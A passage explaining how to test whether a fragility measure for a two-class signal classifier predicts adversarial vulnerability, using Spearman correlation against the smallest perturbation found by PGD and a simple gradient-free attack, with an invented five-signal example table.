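Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five signals from a two-class model, including A and B from before.

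| Signal | Probability | Sum of slopes | Estimated distance | Smallest perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.70 | 4.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.99 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.60 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.95 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The correlation with the smallest perturbation is 0.9 for the estimated distance and 0.7 for plain confidence. For FI it is −0.7, because FI ranks the signals in the reverse order of confidence. The softmax output therefore already contains the same information as FI, though a tester who saw only FI's correlation might think it was a useful warning of fragility. Any measure that needs gradients should beat plain confidence by enough to justify the extra work. The calculation should also be repeated among signals of similar confidence, where confidence can't help much.

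Five signals are far too few for a test, since a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. With several hundred, the tester can resample them repeatedly and see how often the measure still beats confidence. Testing whether a measure can rank models requires a dozen or more networks that differ in architecture and training method. The test is then the correlation, across networks, between the median of the measure and the median smallest perturbation.

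The last step repeats the search with an attack that uses no gradients. A simple version raises or lowers every reading by epsilon at random, then reverses the changes on a random stretch and keeps the reversal if the margin falls. This attack may need many queries and will often find larger perturbations than PGD. The tester should therefore keep the smaller of the two results for each signal.

Gradient measures and gradient attacks share errors, so testing one against the other can make a bad measure look good. In the example, signal C may look safe only because some units have saturated, which makes both the estimate and PGD miss its steepest slopes. If the gradient-free attack then causes C to be misclassified with a change of 0.04, the correlation for the estimated distance drops from 0.9 to −0.1.
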